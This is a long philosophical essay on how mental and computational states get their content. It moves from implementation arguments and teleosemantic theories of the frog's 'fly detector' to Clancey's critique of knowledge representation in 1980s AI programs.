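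The stone also lacks the transitions that the program allows but doesn't use on this occasion. Suppose the program controls a lamp and switches between A and B only when someone presses a button. The stone's labels match a run in which someone pressed the button every minute. If nobody had pressed it at 12:02, a real lamp controller would have stayed in B, but the stone would still have gone on to s3, which the observer has labelled A.

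Chalmers found that his requirement is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose an object contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. An observer labels successive clock states A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1, and C, D, C, D when it is at 2. The object then satisfies a program in which A alternates with B, and C alternates with D. Even if the dial is only ever at 1, the object satisfies the transitions between C and D, because it would have made them if the dial had been at 2. Chalmers concluded that programs without inputs are too simple to describe a mind.

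Adding inputs helps but does not solve the problem. If a device prints zero whatever number it receives, and also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it counts as running a program that checks whether each number is prime and then prints zero either way. Chalmers therefore turned to programs whose states have many parts. A system runs such a program only if each part corresponds to a separate region of the system and the regions affect one another as the program specifies. Very few objects meet this condition for a complex program.

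Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, in which any such object at least reproduces, over a limited time, the sequence of states in one run of a program. This raises the question of why transitions that never happen should make any difference. The question is hard when applied to experience. Chalmers himself cites an argument by the philosopher Tim Maudlin that blocking an unused connection could hardly change what someone is experiencing at that moment. But the question has less force when applied to how a system works. An engineer who flips a bit to see whether a valve stays shut learns what the controller would do in a different state, and the stone's labels don't provide that information.

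If Chalmers is right, the observer doesn't decide whether a system runs a complex program, but this still doesn't settle what the program's states stand for. The two-state lamp controller could equally well track whether a visitor is inside or outside a building, if the visitor pressed the button each time they entered or left. Chalmers's reply also doesn't answer the Chinese room argument. The man would have followed the rules correctly for other questions too, so he runs the program by Chalmers's standard as well as by Searle's.

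### Egan's gloss and the mathematics beneath it

Frances Egan's view fits this result well. In her account, the mathematical function a mechanism computes is part of the scientific explanation, while everyday content such as "fly" or "edge" belongs to a gloss. Egan illustrates this in *How to Think about Mental Content* with a theory of how people reach for things. On this theory, the brain works out how far and in which direction to move the hand by subtracting the hand's position from the target's. Suppose the hand is 10 centimetres to the right and 20 ahead of some fixed point, and a cup is 30 to the right and 50 ahead. Subtraction gives a movement of 20 to the right and 30 ahead. A sailor who knew the positions of a ship and some buried treasure relative to the home port could use the same calculation to set a course. The function is the same in both cases, so it does not by itself make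 the calculation about cups or treasure.

Egan also uses David Marr's theory of vision, in which an early stage smooths the image and measures how brightness changes across it. The mechanism would compute the same function even in a world where light behaved differently. Egan (2014) adds that scientists might then assign different contents to its states, much as people reinterpret state Q when the two-bitser moves to Panama.

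For Egan, the scientific theory includes the mathematical function, the steps by which the mechanism computes it, and facts about which internal states normally occur with which things in the environment. Egan holds that this is enough to explain why the organism succeeds. The gloss connects the mathematics with the ability the scientist set out to explain, such as seeing or grasping. It can also name a structure that nobody has yet described in detail, as when Marr called one an EDGE.

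Egan remarks that "mappings are cheap", but she holds that numbers are better than the labels on the stone because a mathematical description has to capture how the mechanism's states cause one another. In *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, a review of Egan's latest book, Orlandi (2026) doubts that such a description gives the states any content, since saying that an object weighs seven grams doesn't make it represent the number seven. *Troubles with mathematical contents* argues that Egan's mathematical contents also fail a common philosophical test for theories of content, which is that the contents be determinate.

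Another difficulty is that scientists use interpretation to choose what to explain. In a comment on Egan's summary of the book, a reader objected that someone who calls part of a frog a "prey-catching mechanism" has already interpreted it. Egan replied that scientists first describe the ability in terms of content but need not explain it that way. This seems right as far as it goes, since one can explain why a frog catches flies by mentioning only neurons and the usual causes of their activity.

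Neander's deeper objection is that if the right content depends on what scientists are trying to explain, it depends on their aims, and an aim is itself a mental state with content. Saying that only the contents in cognitive science are glosses, while people's aims have real content, would avoid the circle but leave the content of those aims unexplained. Egan doesn't take this option, because her book, as Orlandi describes it, treats everyday talk of beliefs as a gloss too.

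Heemskerk offers a counterexample from neuroscience. Doris Tsao and Le Chang recorded from cells in the brains of macaques looking at faces. Some cells responded mainly to the shape of a face and others mainly to its appearance (such as skin texture and hue). Both kinds computed the same function, a dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers item by item and adds up the results. Heemskerk argues that the researchers could tell the two kinds apart only by their content. However, Egan's theory already includes facts about what normally accompanies a cell's activity. Egan could say that activity in one kind of cell varies with shape and activity in the other varies with appearance, and leave open whether this amounts to content.

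The best reply to Egan is Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science*, because it accepts that correlations alone don't settle what a state represents and looks for something other than the scientist's interests to narrow it down. Shea considers a rat that sets off in one direction from a certain place in a maze and finds food. A cell in its brain is active while it is at that place. The activity correlates with the rat's location, but it may also correlate with a little black dot on the floor. Only the location helps explain why setting off in that direction led to food, and so why the rat learned to do it again. The dot would matter only as a sign of the location. Shea concludes that the cell's activity represents the location, regardless of what a scientist wants to know.

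Shea treats the frog in the same way. Swallowing a fly helps a frog survive, but the fly's blackness does not, so the frog's state represents something like a fly and not a small black thing. He concedes that his account may not settle whether the content is "fly" or "flying nutritious object". He also argues that Egan's correlations can explain how an animal reliably brings about a result, but not why that result counts as a success.

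Egan could reply that Shea's choice to ask why the behaviour lasted, rather than how the mechanism works now, reflects his own interests. Shea's account doesn't prove that only the first question matters for content. But the answer to that question depends on what happened to the rat and the frog, and a scientist with different interests could not change it.

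## Content fixed by information, function and error, from 1981

Shea's appeal to what happened to the rat belongs to a project that took shape with Fred Dretske's book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). The project aims to explain why an internal state stands for one thing and not another, using only facts that don't already involve meaning. Neander calls this position naturalism.

### Information without error

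Dretske started from the sense in which smoke means fire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, his definition is roughly that a state R indicates a condition C if C obtains and the probability of C, given R, is one, so long as certain background conditions hold. An earlier version of the entry repeats his doorbell example. As long as only visitors ring the doorbell, its ringing indicates that someone is at the door. If people start making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels start ringing them, the ringing no longer indicates this.

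Dretske's 1981 definition also mentioned what the receiver of a signal already knows. Knowledge is about things, so a theory of meaning that relied on it would assume what it was trying to explain. Dretske left this part out when he turned to representation.

Indication doesn't allow for misrepresentation, and neither does the toy theory on which a state represents whatever causes it. If squirrels can ring a bell, its ringing indicates only "visitor or squirrel", so it isn't wrong when a squirrel rings it.

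Requiring a strong correlation instead of a perfect one is not enough to determine what a state means. Suppose the steam controller's byte switches on 100 times in a year, 97 times because the pressure is high and three times because the wiring is damp. Given the byte, the probability of high pressure is 0.97, but the probability of "high pressure or damp wiring" is 1. A rule that picks the most probable condition picks the second, so the three false alarms count as true. A rule that accepts any probability above 0.95 accepts both conditions, and someone has to choose that threshold. The most probable condition also tends to be vague, since "something is in front of the toad" is always at least as probable as "something is in front of the toad and slightly to the left". Egan (2022), in *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science*, recounts that Neander raised a similar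 objection to a later suggestion of Dretske's, because toads locate prey more precisely than the suggestion allowed.

In 1986 Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, and a state could likewise have the function of indicating food but fail to indicate it. Dretske seems to have meant functions that come from history. Hearts both pump and thump, but only pumping is their function, because only pumping helped earlier animals survive and breed.

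Dretske tested the proposal on ocean bacteria that live without oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them line up with the earth's magnetic field and steer them down into sediment with little oxygen. An experimenter with a bar magnet can lead them up instead, which kills them. If the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, the bacteria have made a mistake. But we could equally say that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, in which case the magnets worked perfectly. He concluded that the bacteria are not a clear case of error.

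The same difficulty affects any creature with only one way of detecting something, because a state that indicates the distant thing also indicates the nearer cue. Dretske responded by requiring learning. A creature that can keep learning new ways to recognise food has no fixed list of cues that its state could stand for instead of food. The philosopher Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so every creature ends up with a finite list. The requirement also seemed to rule out error in senses an animal is born with, and Dretske later dropped it as a general condition.

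### What excites a frog's optic nerve

Most of the later debate concerns an experiment on frogs. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, began from the frog's odd way of feeding. A frog will starve to death among food that doesn't move, but it leaps at anything the size of an insect or worm that moves like one. (The second author is the same Maturana who later denied that nervous systems work with representations.)

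Earlier experimenters had mostly tested the eye with small spots of light. Lettvin and colleagues wanted to use things that a frog would eat or flee from, along with various shapes. They recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve while the frog faced the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere, 14 inches across. They could slide small objects along the inside by moving a large magnet over the outside.

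They found four main kinds of fibre. One kind responded to sharp edges, another to moving edges and another to dimming. The fourth kind, which they called convexity detectors, responded to small dark objects with a curved or pointed boundary. When they moved a dark square wider than a fibre's field of view across that field, the fibre responded if a corner came first but not if a straight side did. It didn't respond when they waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's height, in front of the eye. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but stopped when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

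Lettvin and colleagues wrote that they had been tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". The word "bug" is an observer's reading, since the fibre responded to the object on the photograph, which was not a bug. The researchers compared the eye to a man who watches clouds and reports them in code to a weather station, and said that anyone who can see the same sky can soon work out the code. This is true if we already know that he is reporting clouds. If his code word might mean either "dark cloud" or "rain soon", looking at the sky may not be enough.

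Philosophers have mostly kept using the example of frogs and flies, but later research on toads, which catch prey in much the same way, points to cells deeper in the brain. According to Egan, no type of fibre from the toad's retina responds in a pattern that matches the toad's behaviour. T5-2 cells in the optic tectum, a region of the midbrain, match it better. They respond to worm-like shapes that move lengthwise, and their activity makes the toad turn towards the shape.

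### Fly, food or small dark moving thing

Suppose that every small, dark, moving thing in a certain pond is a fly. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that snapping at small, dark, moving things is then just as useful to a frog as snapping at flies, because the frog would snap at the same things either way. We can also describe the function of its detector as detecting flies or as detecting small, dark, moving things. If the content depends on which description we choose, it again depends on an observer.

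Ruth Millikan's answer, published in 1984 and condensed in 1989, is to look at the part of the system that uses the state, which she calls the consumer. She calls the part that makes the state the producer. In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the mechanisms that shoot out the tongue are the consumer. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) applies the idea to a monkey's alarm call, whose content is the circumstance that makes the listening monkeys' response appropriate.

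Millikan finds the content of the frog's state by first asking what past tongue mechanisms did that helped them spread, which was to feed frogs. She then asks what had to be true when the state occurred for the mechanisms to feed frogs in the usual way. There had to be food where the frog snapped, so the state means "there is frog food here now". It doesn't mean "fly", because any other nourishing insect would have served as well, or "light on the retina", because light doesn't feed a frog.

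Reliability matters much less on this theory than on Dretske's. Beavers slap their tails on the water to warn others, who dive for cover. Diving does a beaver little harm and may save its life, so the splash can mean "danger" even if many splashes are false alarms, provided that enough have been right to make diving worthwhile.

Content can also vary systematically. A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the direction and length of part of the dance vary with the direction and distance of the nectar. Other bees fly accordingly. Millikan's theory gives every dance in this range a meaning, including one that no bee has performed before.

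The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Millikan's account with Neander's, which starts from the producer. A frog's visual system reacts to how things look and has never reacted to how nourishing they are. Natural selection can only favour an ability that some animals have, so it can't have favoured frogs whose eyes detected nutrition. Neander concludes that the state means something like "small, dark, moving thing". She rules out light on the retina as the content by adding that the visual system evolved to respond to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

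Neander's theory still allows for error, although less than Millikan's. For example, frogs with certain kinds of brain damage will try to catch an experimenter's hand.

| What the frog snaps at | If the state means "frog food" (Millikan) | If it means "small, dark, moving thing" (Neander) |
|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct |
| A small moving lead pellet | Mistake | Correct |
| A large hand, after brain damage | Mistake | Mistake |

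A fly that carries an infection or sits near a hungry crow does a frog little good, so critics have asked whether Millikan's theory implies that the frog represents "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the frog's eye receives no information about infections or crows, so it can't have the function of producing a state that matches them. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on what the system producing the state can detect, which brings Millikan's theory closer to Neander's.

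Paul Pietroski invented a harder case. A mutation gives some members of a colour-blind species, the kimu, a brain state caused by red things. They enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb a hill towards something red, such as the rising sun. The climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state means "fewer snorf this way". Pietroski points out that if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly walk towards it, even though they might never have seen a snorf and might be unable to recognise one. Millikan accepts that her theory has this result. She argues that the properties an animal represents need not be the ones that cause its states, since no animal can see that a plant is nourishing.

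Neander's theory avoids this result, but it implies that a frog that fills its stomach with lead has made no mistake. The theory also covers only the senses. Because it relies on causes, it doesn't explain how someone can think about tomorrow, which can't have caused the thought.

### What would decide between them

Millikan and Neander agree about how the frog works and how it evolved, so another experiment on the frog would not obviously settle their dispute. Many philosophers have appealed to what seems natural to say. Schulte (2012), in *How Frogs See the World*, recommends asking instead which theory assigns contents that fit the best scientific explanations of what animals do. Schulte (2023), in *Mental Content*, describes a wider "explanatory turn" of this kind.

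Neander's theory does well by that test. Standard theories of vision hold that the brain represents the visible surfaces of things before it represents anything deeper about them, whereas on Millikan's theory the frog represents food directly. The toad's T5-2 cells respond to a worm-like shape and ignore food that lacks it. Egan thinks this decisively favours Neander's theory over others that base content on function. But which theory is better depends on what one wants to explain. Carolyn Price, who defends a theory like Millikan's, thinks content should make sense of behaviour, and that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red.

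Small changes to the definition can also change what a state means. Collier's *Seeing Past Causes* compares Neander's theory with one on which the state has the function of varying along with something, whether or not that thing causes it. The toad's state means "wormy" on Neander's theory, but both "wormy" and "prey" on the other. Withrington's *Frogs recognize prey* (2024) offers a version that combines causes with behaviour.

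In *A Tale of Two Froggies*, Allen doubts that the frog is worth so much effort. Philosophers ask whether its state means "food" or "food or pellet", but nothing in the frog corresponds to the English word "or", and we have no reason to expect any English phrase to match the signal exactly. Allen adds that scientists don't argue about how to translate frogs' signals and don't use the translations for anything in particular.

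Chickens give a certain call when they see a bird of prey, but only if other chickens are around to benefit. Ethologists translate the call as "avian predator present". They leave out the other chickens, although their presence is among the call's causes and the call would be useless without them. So they distinguish what the call means both from what causes it and from what makes it useful. Allen proposes judging theories of content by the success of the sciences that adopt them. This is sensible, but Egan could accept it too. A realist has to add that a successful science of animal signals succeeds because the signals already had those contents before anyone translated them.

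### Error that the system can detect

On Millikan's theory, a frog that swallows a lead pellet has made a mistake, but only someone who knows about frogs, lead and evolution could tell. Mark Bickhard thinks a theory of representation must also explain how a system could find out that it is wrong. Gładziejewski sets out Bickhard's argument in *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*.

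Bickhard objects to treating representations as codes, whose parts correspond to parts of the world as a mark in wax corresponds to the signet ring that made it. An engineer can check the byte in the steam controller against a pressure gauge. The controller can't, because it would need a second state to represent whether the first matched the pressure, a third to check the second, and so on without end.

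Bickhard's alternative begins with action. A candle flame keeps itself going by vaporising wax, but can do this in only one way. A bacterium has two ways, swimming while the sugar around it is increasing and tumbling when it is decreasing. Complex animals often have several actions open to them, and Bickhard holds that they have internal states that indicate which ones. Each action will help the animal only under certain conditions, and for him these conditions are the content of the state. He sometimes adds that the state indicates what internal result should follow.

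Suppose that when a frog snaps, its nervous system prepares for the feeling of something on the tongue. If the fly escapes and the feeling doesn't come, the mismatch could make the frog snap again or change what it snaps at in future. The frog would then have registered a failure by comparing two internal states, without needing to compare its state with the fly. Von Uexküll's tick does something similar when it lands on a cold object and climbs back up its twig.

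However, the tick that drinks warm fluid through a membrane detects no error, and neither does the bacterium that follows a bar magnet upwards. If Bickhard's demand applies to every representation, these creatures don't misrepresent anything. Many people would accept that about the bacterium, but it is harder to accept about a person who believes a forged letter and dies without finding out. Bickhard can say that people are able to detect forgeries, even though this person didn't, but then his answer depends heavily on what "able" means, since a frog could detect lead pellets if it had a slightly different tongue.

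A failed action is also only a sign that something was wrong. The frog may miss because there was no fly, because it misjudged the distance or because its tongue was slow, and a frog with a numb tongue might register a failure with the fly already in its mouth. So Bickhard's proposal explains how an animal can have the evidence it needs to learn from its errors, but it explains less convincingly what makes a state wrong.

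### More than a relay

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey raised a different objection to many theories of content. He argued that calling a state a representation explains something only if the state does a recognisably representational job. He called the need to show this the job description challenge, and argued that many supposed representations fail it because they only pass on an effect from one part of a system to the next.

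The byte in the steam controller has trouble meeting it. An engineer could replace the byte with a wire from the sensor to the valve, and nobody would say that the wire represents high pressure. Gładziejewski makes the same objection to Bickhard, and to a related theory by Michael Anderson and Gregg Rosenberg on which a state represents whatever it standardly guides actions towards. He imagines a creature with two parts. One part has two states, which make the other part approach a thing or avoid it. On Anderson and Rosenberg's theory, the state that causes approach might represent food. But once we know that it causes approach, it is unclear what we learn by adding that it represents something. The theory also requires that the creature's actions be open to rational interpretation, which seems to make content depend on an observer again.

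The frog's state may fail the challenge as well. According to Egan, activity in the toad's T5-2 cells produces the turn "directly, without further processing", which sounds like a relay. But it matters which cells are active, because neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring places and the toad turns towards the place the active cells respond to. Lettvin and colleagues had found four such maps in the frog's tectum, one above the other and exactly aligned. About three months after they cut an optic nerve, its fibres had grown back to their old positions in all four. The case that the toad represents *where* something is therefore looks stronger than the case that it represents *what* it is.

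Maps are the usual model for what philosophers call structural representation. A hiker's map is useful because the places on it are arranged like the places in the landscape. Certain cells in a rat's brain are active when the rat is at particular locations, and the strengths of the connections between these cells correspond to the distances between the locations. Defenders of structural representation usually set four conditions. The internal structure must match the structure of something outside, the match must guide what the animal does, the animal must be able to use the structure when the thing isn't there, and the animal must be able to detect a mismatch. A rat that plans a route before it moves meets the third condition. The byte can't meet it, because all it does is open the valve when it is set.

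A map can also be partly wrong. If it shows the food and the nest correctly but puts a wall in the wrong place, a rat that uses it will go astray near the wall and nowhere else. An error in a map therefore has a location, unlike an error in a single on-off signal.

Matching structures are easy to find, though. An observer can match a stone's conditions to the states of a program, and could probably find some pattern among a rat's neurons that matches the London Underground. Defenders answer that a match counts only if the animal's success depends on it. Gładziejewski therefore wants a theory with two parts, one about correspondence and one about guiding action.

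Shea's theory combines most of these ideas. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a system has representations if it meets three conditions. It produces some result in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. Natural selection, learning or the result's contribution to the system's survival explains why it keeps producing that result. It produces the result using internal parts that either correlate with things outside the system or match their structure. A rat that reaches food from several starting points, and has learned to do so because it found food before, meets all three conditions.

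Shea's conditions are not very demanding. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails the first condition, but one that also closes them when the light changes barely meets it. Some critics think Shea counts too many things as representations, and a follower of Ramsey would probably say that some of them are only relays.

### Whether function brings the observer back

All these theories except the earliest rely on functions or something like them, so they fix content without an observer only if functions don't depend on one. On Robert Cummins's account, a part's function is its contribution to whatever activity someone is analysing. Functions then depend on the analyst's interests. For example, someone analysing how doctors diagnose heart disease could say that thumping is a function of the heart.

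The historical account is more promising because pumping helps explain why hearts exist and thumping doesn't, regardless of anyone's interests. The account also answers part of Fodor's objection, since even when two things always occur together, only one of them may help a trait spread.

But a trait usually spreads through a long chain of effects. Neander's example is a change in an antelope's blood that let it take in more oxygen, and so graze on higher ground, eat better and leave more young. In the frog, the chain runs from detecting a small dark thing to catching it, being fed and breeding. Neander's theory picks out an early link and Millikan's a later one, each by a general rule, but all the links are part of the history, which doesn't determine which rule to use. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a blog post about this project, Egan wrote that no existing naturalistic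 account picks out fine-grained, determinate content. Dennett goes further and treats function itself as a matter of interpretation.

The frog's history can't justify the reading "stock prices", because stock prices appear nowhere in the chain. The remaining choice, between "food" and "small dark thing", is narrow. One recent defence compares this uncertainty to ordinary vagueness and argues that it doesn't spread to human beliefs. But Buckner, in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that theories based on history face a persistent tension between assigning definite contents and allowing for error, and he proposes a forward-looking theory instead.

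Egan doubts that cognitive science needs functions of this kind. Suppose a theorist interprets a device's states as numbers and takes it to be adding. If the device enters the states for 57 and 43 and then the state for 99, it has made a mistake, and the theorist can say so without knowing the device's history. But this standard of error depends on the theorist's interpretation, because the same change of state might be correct under a different assignment of numbers.

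The philosopher Donald Davidson's story of Swampman raises a problem for theories that base content on history. Particles collide by accident and form an exact copy of Davidson, who talks like him and whom nobody can tell apart from him. But Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on the historical account his parts have no functions, and on Millikan's and Neander's theories he has no beliefs. Millikan and Neander reply that our reaction to such a case doesn't settle what meaning is, just as a liquid that looks exactly like water may turn out not to be water. Even if they are right, their theories remove the observer by making content depend on events that the system may have no access to, including the history of its ancestors, who are outside it much as an observer is.

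Shea's theory allows a designer's intentions to take the place of history. The byte in the steam controller might then mean "high pressure", but only because of the engineer's intentions. Learning, by contrast, can give a system functions that no one chose, which matters for trained systems such as language models.

Other philosophers have tried to base functions on the present. For Bickhard, an action's function depends on whether it helps to maintain the organism now. Bence Nanay proposes that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman could have functions of that kind. But if a keeper gave a frog a fly every time it snapped at a pellet, then on Nanay's theory the frog's state might come to mean "pellet", much as the two-bitser's state changed its meaning in Panama. The keeper would have changed the state's meaning by feeding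 the frog, regardless of how the keeper interpreted the state.

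## Clancey names the problem in artificial intelligence, 1989–1993

Nobody designed the frog's nervous system, so philosophers look to its history to explain what gives its states content. AI researchers in the 1980s seemed to have an easier case, because they had written the contents of their programs' memories themselves and could say what each item meant. William Clancey, who built medical programs of this kind, came to think that having written the contents had misled researchers about what their programs knew.

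### The program's knowledge

An expert system gives advice in a narrow field by applying rules that an engineer has written after talking to a specialist. The best-known example is MYCIN, which a team at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. Its memory could hold statements such as "a pregnant woman is a compromised host", where "compromised host" means someone with weakened defences against infection.

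The builders called the stored rules a "knowledge base", and it seemed unproblematic to speak of "the program's knowledge", since a specialist knew the rules, an engineer typed them in, and the program then gave similar advice. Researchers complained of a "knowledge acquisition bottleneck", as if the rules were already in the specialist's head and the only difficulty was getting them into the machine. Clancey had once shared this view, and his dissertation was about the "transfer" of expertise.

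In *The Knowledge Level Reinterpreted*, Clancey (1989) rejected the view that the model a specialist and an engineer produce describes what is stored in the specialist's brain. He argued that the two construct the model together, often for the first time, and that it describes how the specialist deals with patients. He compared this with a fault in a Stanford computer that crashed every autumn, when the first October rains wet the phone lines to Santa Cruz and flooded the machine with false signals. Nobody could have found the fault in the machine's blueprints, because it arose from how the machine interacted with its surroundings. He thought that, similarly, an observer ascribes what we call knowledge to a person to explain a pattern in how the person and the surroundings interact.

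The comparison supports only part of this. The rain explains why the computer crashed in October, but the false signals still had to change something inside it. Similarly, a specialist's skill could depend on stored structures even if the engineer's rules don't copy them.

### Two questions about a robot

Clancey named the frame-of-reference problem in a conference paper, also from 1989, in which he asked who owns the representations in AI programs and where the knowledge is. He called all these programs "robots", even models of human thinking that ran on an ordinary computer, to remind researchers that they had designed them. He found that people had located the knowledge in four places: the robot's memory, the designer's specification, the relation between the robot and its surroundings, and an observer's statements.

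A classical planning program stores a map of its world, statements about what each action does, and rules for combining actions into a plan. To fetch a box from the next room, it might plan to go to the door, open it, go through and pick up the box. Programs that handled language stored grammars and scripts, like the restaurant script in Searle's example. Clancey objected that all these stored structures describe regularities an observer would notice in a robot's behaviour. The designer writes the observer's description into the robot, which then follows it as instructions.

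Relying on stored statements also posed a practical difficulty. A robot moving through a building can't know in advance whether the next closed door will open from the left or the right, and it may not have time to work everything out from stored statements.

### Rosenschein's definition

The computer scientist Stanley Rosenschein located a machine's knowledge in its designer's specification. In *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, Rosenschein (1985) proposed to define knowledge by the relation between the machine's state and the state of its environment. The standard view was that a machine knows a fact if its memory contains a sentence stating the fact, or sentences from which the fact follows. But on that view someone has to say what the sentences mean, and a designer's interpretation of them can change. Under Rosenschein's definition, a machine can have knowledge without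 storing any sentences, as Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) pointed out in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*.

The 1994 online survey *Rosenschein and Kaelbling* quotes a later version of the definition. Under this version, a machine state carries the information that p if p is true in every possible situation where the machine is in that state.

Suppose a small robot has a switch behind its front bumper, and the switch turns on one bit of memory. The robot's world contains walls, chairs and open floor.

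| Situation | Bumper bit | Something is touching the bumper | A wall is touching the bumper |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot has run into a wall | On | True | True |
| The robot has run into a chair leg | On | True | False |
| The robot is on open floor | Off | False | False |

"Something is touching the bumper" is true in both situations in which the bit is on, so the bit carries that information. "A wall is touching the bumper" is false in one of them, so the bit doesn't carry that information, even when the robot has hit a wall. An advantage of this definition is that it makes a designer who has labelled the bit WALL wrong about what information the bit carries.

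However, the answer depends on the designer's list of possible situations. If the robot never leaves an empty room, the second row disappears and the same bit, with the same wiring, carries the information that a wall is touching. If the switch can stick, the bit carries only the information that something is touching or the switch has stuck.

Rosenschein's definition, like Dretske's definition of indication, requires certainty and so doesn't allow for error. It also doesn't assign a state a single content. When the bit is on, the switch is also closed and something is blocking the robot's way, so the bit carries this information too.

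Leslie Kaelbling, who worked with Rosenschein, described RULER, a program that builds circuits to a designer's specification. The designer specifies what the inputs mean (such as "whenever bit 1 is on, it is raining"), which facts are fixed (such as "whenever it is raining, the ground is wet"), and how things change (such as "if the ground is wet, it stays wet until the sun comes out"). The designer then asks for an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet, and RULER produces a circuit.

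Suppose it rains from nine until ten and the circuit also has a sun sensor. The output bit comes on at nine and stays on after ten, until the sun comes out. The ground may still be wet then, but the circuit no longer has the information that it is. No part of the finished circuit contains a sentence about rain, because RULER did all the reasoning beforehand.

Now suppose someone moves the robot to a covered courtyard and leaves the rain sensor on the roof. The circuit works as before, but the ground is dry when the output bit comes on. The bit carried information about the ground only as long as the designer's three kinds of statement were true, and the robot cannot check them.

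Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1990), in *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems*, report an attempt to relax the demand for certainty by letting a state make a condition only probable. But a condition that is very likely given the state of one part of a machine may be very unlikely given the state of another. If the bumper bit is on, something is probably touching the robot, unless another sensor shows that the switch has jammed. A designer therefore can't simply build the parts separately and add up the information they carry.

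Clancey welcomed Rosenschein's approach because it treats knowledge as the designer's tool for building a machine rather than something placed inside it. But he thought Rosenschein still wrote as if the specification described an objective world. A specification consists of words and equations, which a designer can reinterpret as easily as the sentences in a classical planner's memory. This objection is right about the choice of words, since the designer decided to speak of wet ground and not, say, slippery ground. But once the designer has fixed what "wet" means and where the robot will be, the designer no longer decides whether the output bit carries that information.

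### The ice cube I just kicked

Clancey's third answer is that the knowledge lies in a relation the robot maintains with its surroundings. His example is the work of Philip Agre, who wrote the program Pengi with David Chapman. Pengi plays a video game in which bees chase a penguin through a maze of ice blocks, and the penguin can kill a bee by kicking a block at it (Vera and Simon, 1993, *Situated Action*). The program has rules such as "when you are being chased, run away", and it doesn't plan ahead.

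A conventional program might record that block 213 is at position 427, 991 and next to bee 23. *Situated Activity*, a set of lecture notes from Hampshire College, contrasts this with Pengi, which refers to things with expressions like "the-block-I'm-pushing". The conventional program has to track every block and bee by number, while Pengi only has to register whichever block it is pushing, so the same expression may refer to a different block a minute later.

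Clancey uses a longer example from Agre, "the-ice-cube-that-the-ice-cube-I-just-kicked-will-collide-with". He calls such descriptions indexical because, like the words "I" and "now", they refer to different things depending on who uses them and when. He also calls them functional because they pick out an object by its role in what the agent is doing. In this game, ice cubes are for destroying bees. In Agre's view, the purpose of an internal representation is to maintain a causal relationship with a state of affairs, not to express that state of affairs.

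Clancey concedes that Pengi may not differ fundamentally from a conventional program, since hyphens don't change how a program runs. He thinks the hyphens change how a designer thinks about the program, by making clear that every name in it applies from the agent's position. But Agre and Chapman, rather than Pengi, sorted the game into blocks and bees. Clancey raises this difficulty himself when he asks how an expression like "potentially-attacking-bee" could be a new way of seeing the world for the robot, given that it is only a structure that determines what the robot does.

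### AARON's drawings and Newell's knowledge level

The artist Harold Cohen faced the designer's problem with his drawing program, AARON. He wanted it to produce new pictures of people in a garden, but if he put descriptions of the pictures into the program, he would already have decided what it could draw.

According to Clancey, Cohen dealt with this by making each decision depend on the drawing so far. AARON never plans a line fully in advance. It compares the current state of the drawing with the goal state, and its larger choices depend mostly on how much space is left. It follows rules for a flat surface, such as "find enough space", and stores no picture of the finished result. A gallery visitor sees people standing among plants, some nearer than others. Clancey's fourth answer is that this kind of knowledge belongs to the observer, because the depth the visitor sees isn't part of AARON's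 description of what it is doing.

AARON illustrates how an observer can see more in a program's results than the program uses to produce them. But the program still depends on its designer, as Clancey later acknowledged. It can produce endless drawings, but they all contain fewer than a dozen people, many trees and no crocodiles. Cohen had to rewrite the program four times in about ten years to extend what it could do.

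Clancey also found support in the work of Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI. In 1982, Newell proposed that we can describe an agent at a "knowledge level", by what it knows and wants, without saying how it stores or processes anything. For example, if a colleague wants coffee and knows that the machine is downstairs, we can predict that she will go downstairs. This approach is close to Dennett's intentional stance.

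Clancey collected several of Newell's remarks that seemed puzzling if knowledge was something in the agent's memory. Newell preferred not to call a body of knowledge a memory, and wrote that no finite structure can capture an agent's knowledge of the world. He also wrote that an observer and the observed agent can carry on "without there being any physical structure that is the knowledge". Clancey explained these remarks by treating the knowledge level as an observer's description of how an agent interacts with its environment. Newell came close to saying this himself when he described the knowledge level as an attempt to model an agent's behaviour from information outside the agent.

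This is a plausible reading of the knowledge level, but Clancey also concluded, as Newell did not, that representations exist only where someone can perceive them, as in speech, drawings, programs or silent speech, and never as hidden structures in the brain. Newell thought that symbols inside an agent produce the behaviour we describe at the knowledge level. He could consistently say that no single structure is an agent's knowledge and that many structures represent parts of it.

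### Are all representations relative to the agent?

Clancey concluded from the four cases that representations in computer programs are always indexical and functional. They specify relations between agent and world that a designer wants the machine to maintain, and are never objective in the sense of being true because they correspond to the world.

The cases support a weaker conclusion. Pengi shows that a program can play a fast game without a map, but not that when a program does have a map with fixed coordinates, the map is really about the agent's activity. An indexical description can also still correspond to the world. "It is raining here" depends on where the speaker is, but it is false if the sky above the speaker is clear. Similarly, if Pengi registers a bee as chasing it when the bee is flying away, Pengi's state does not match the game.

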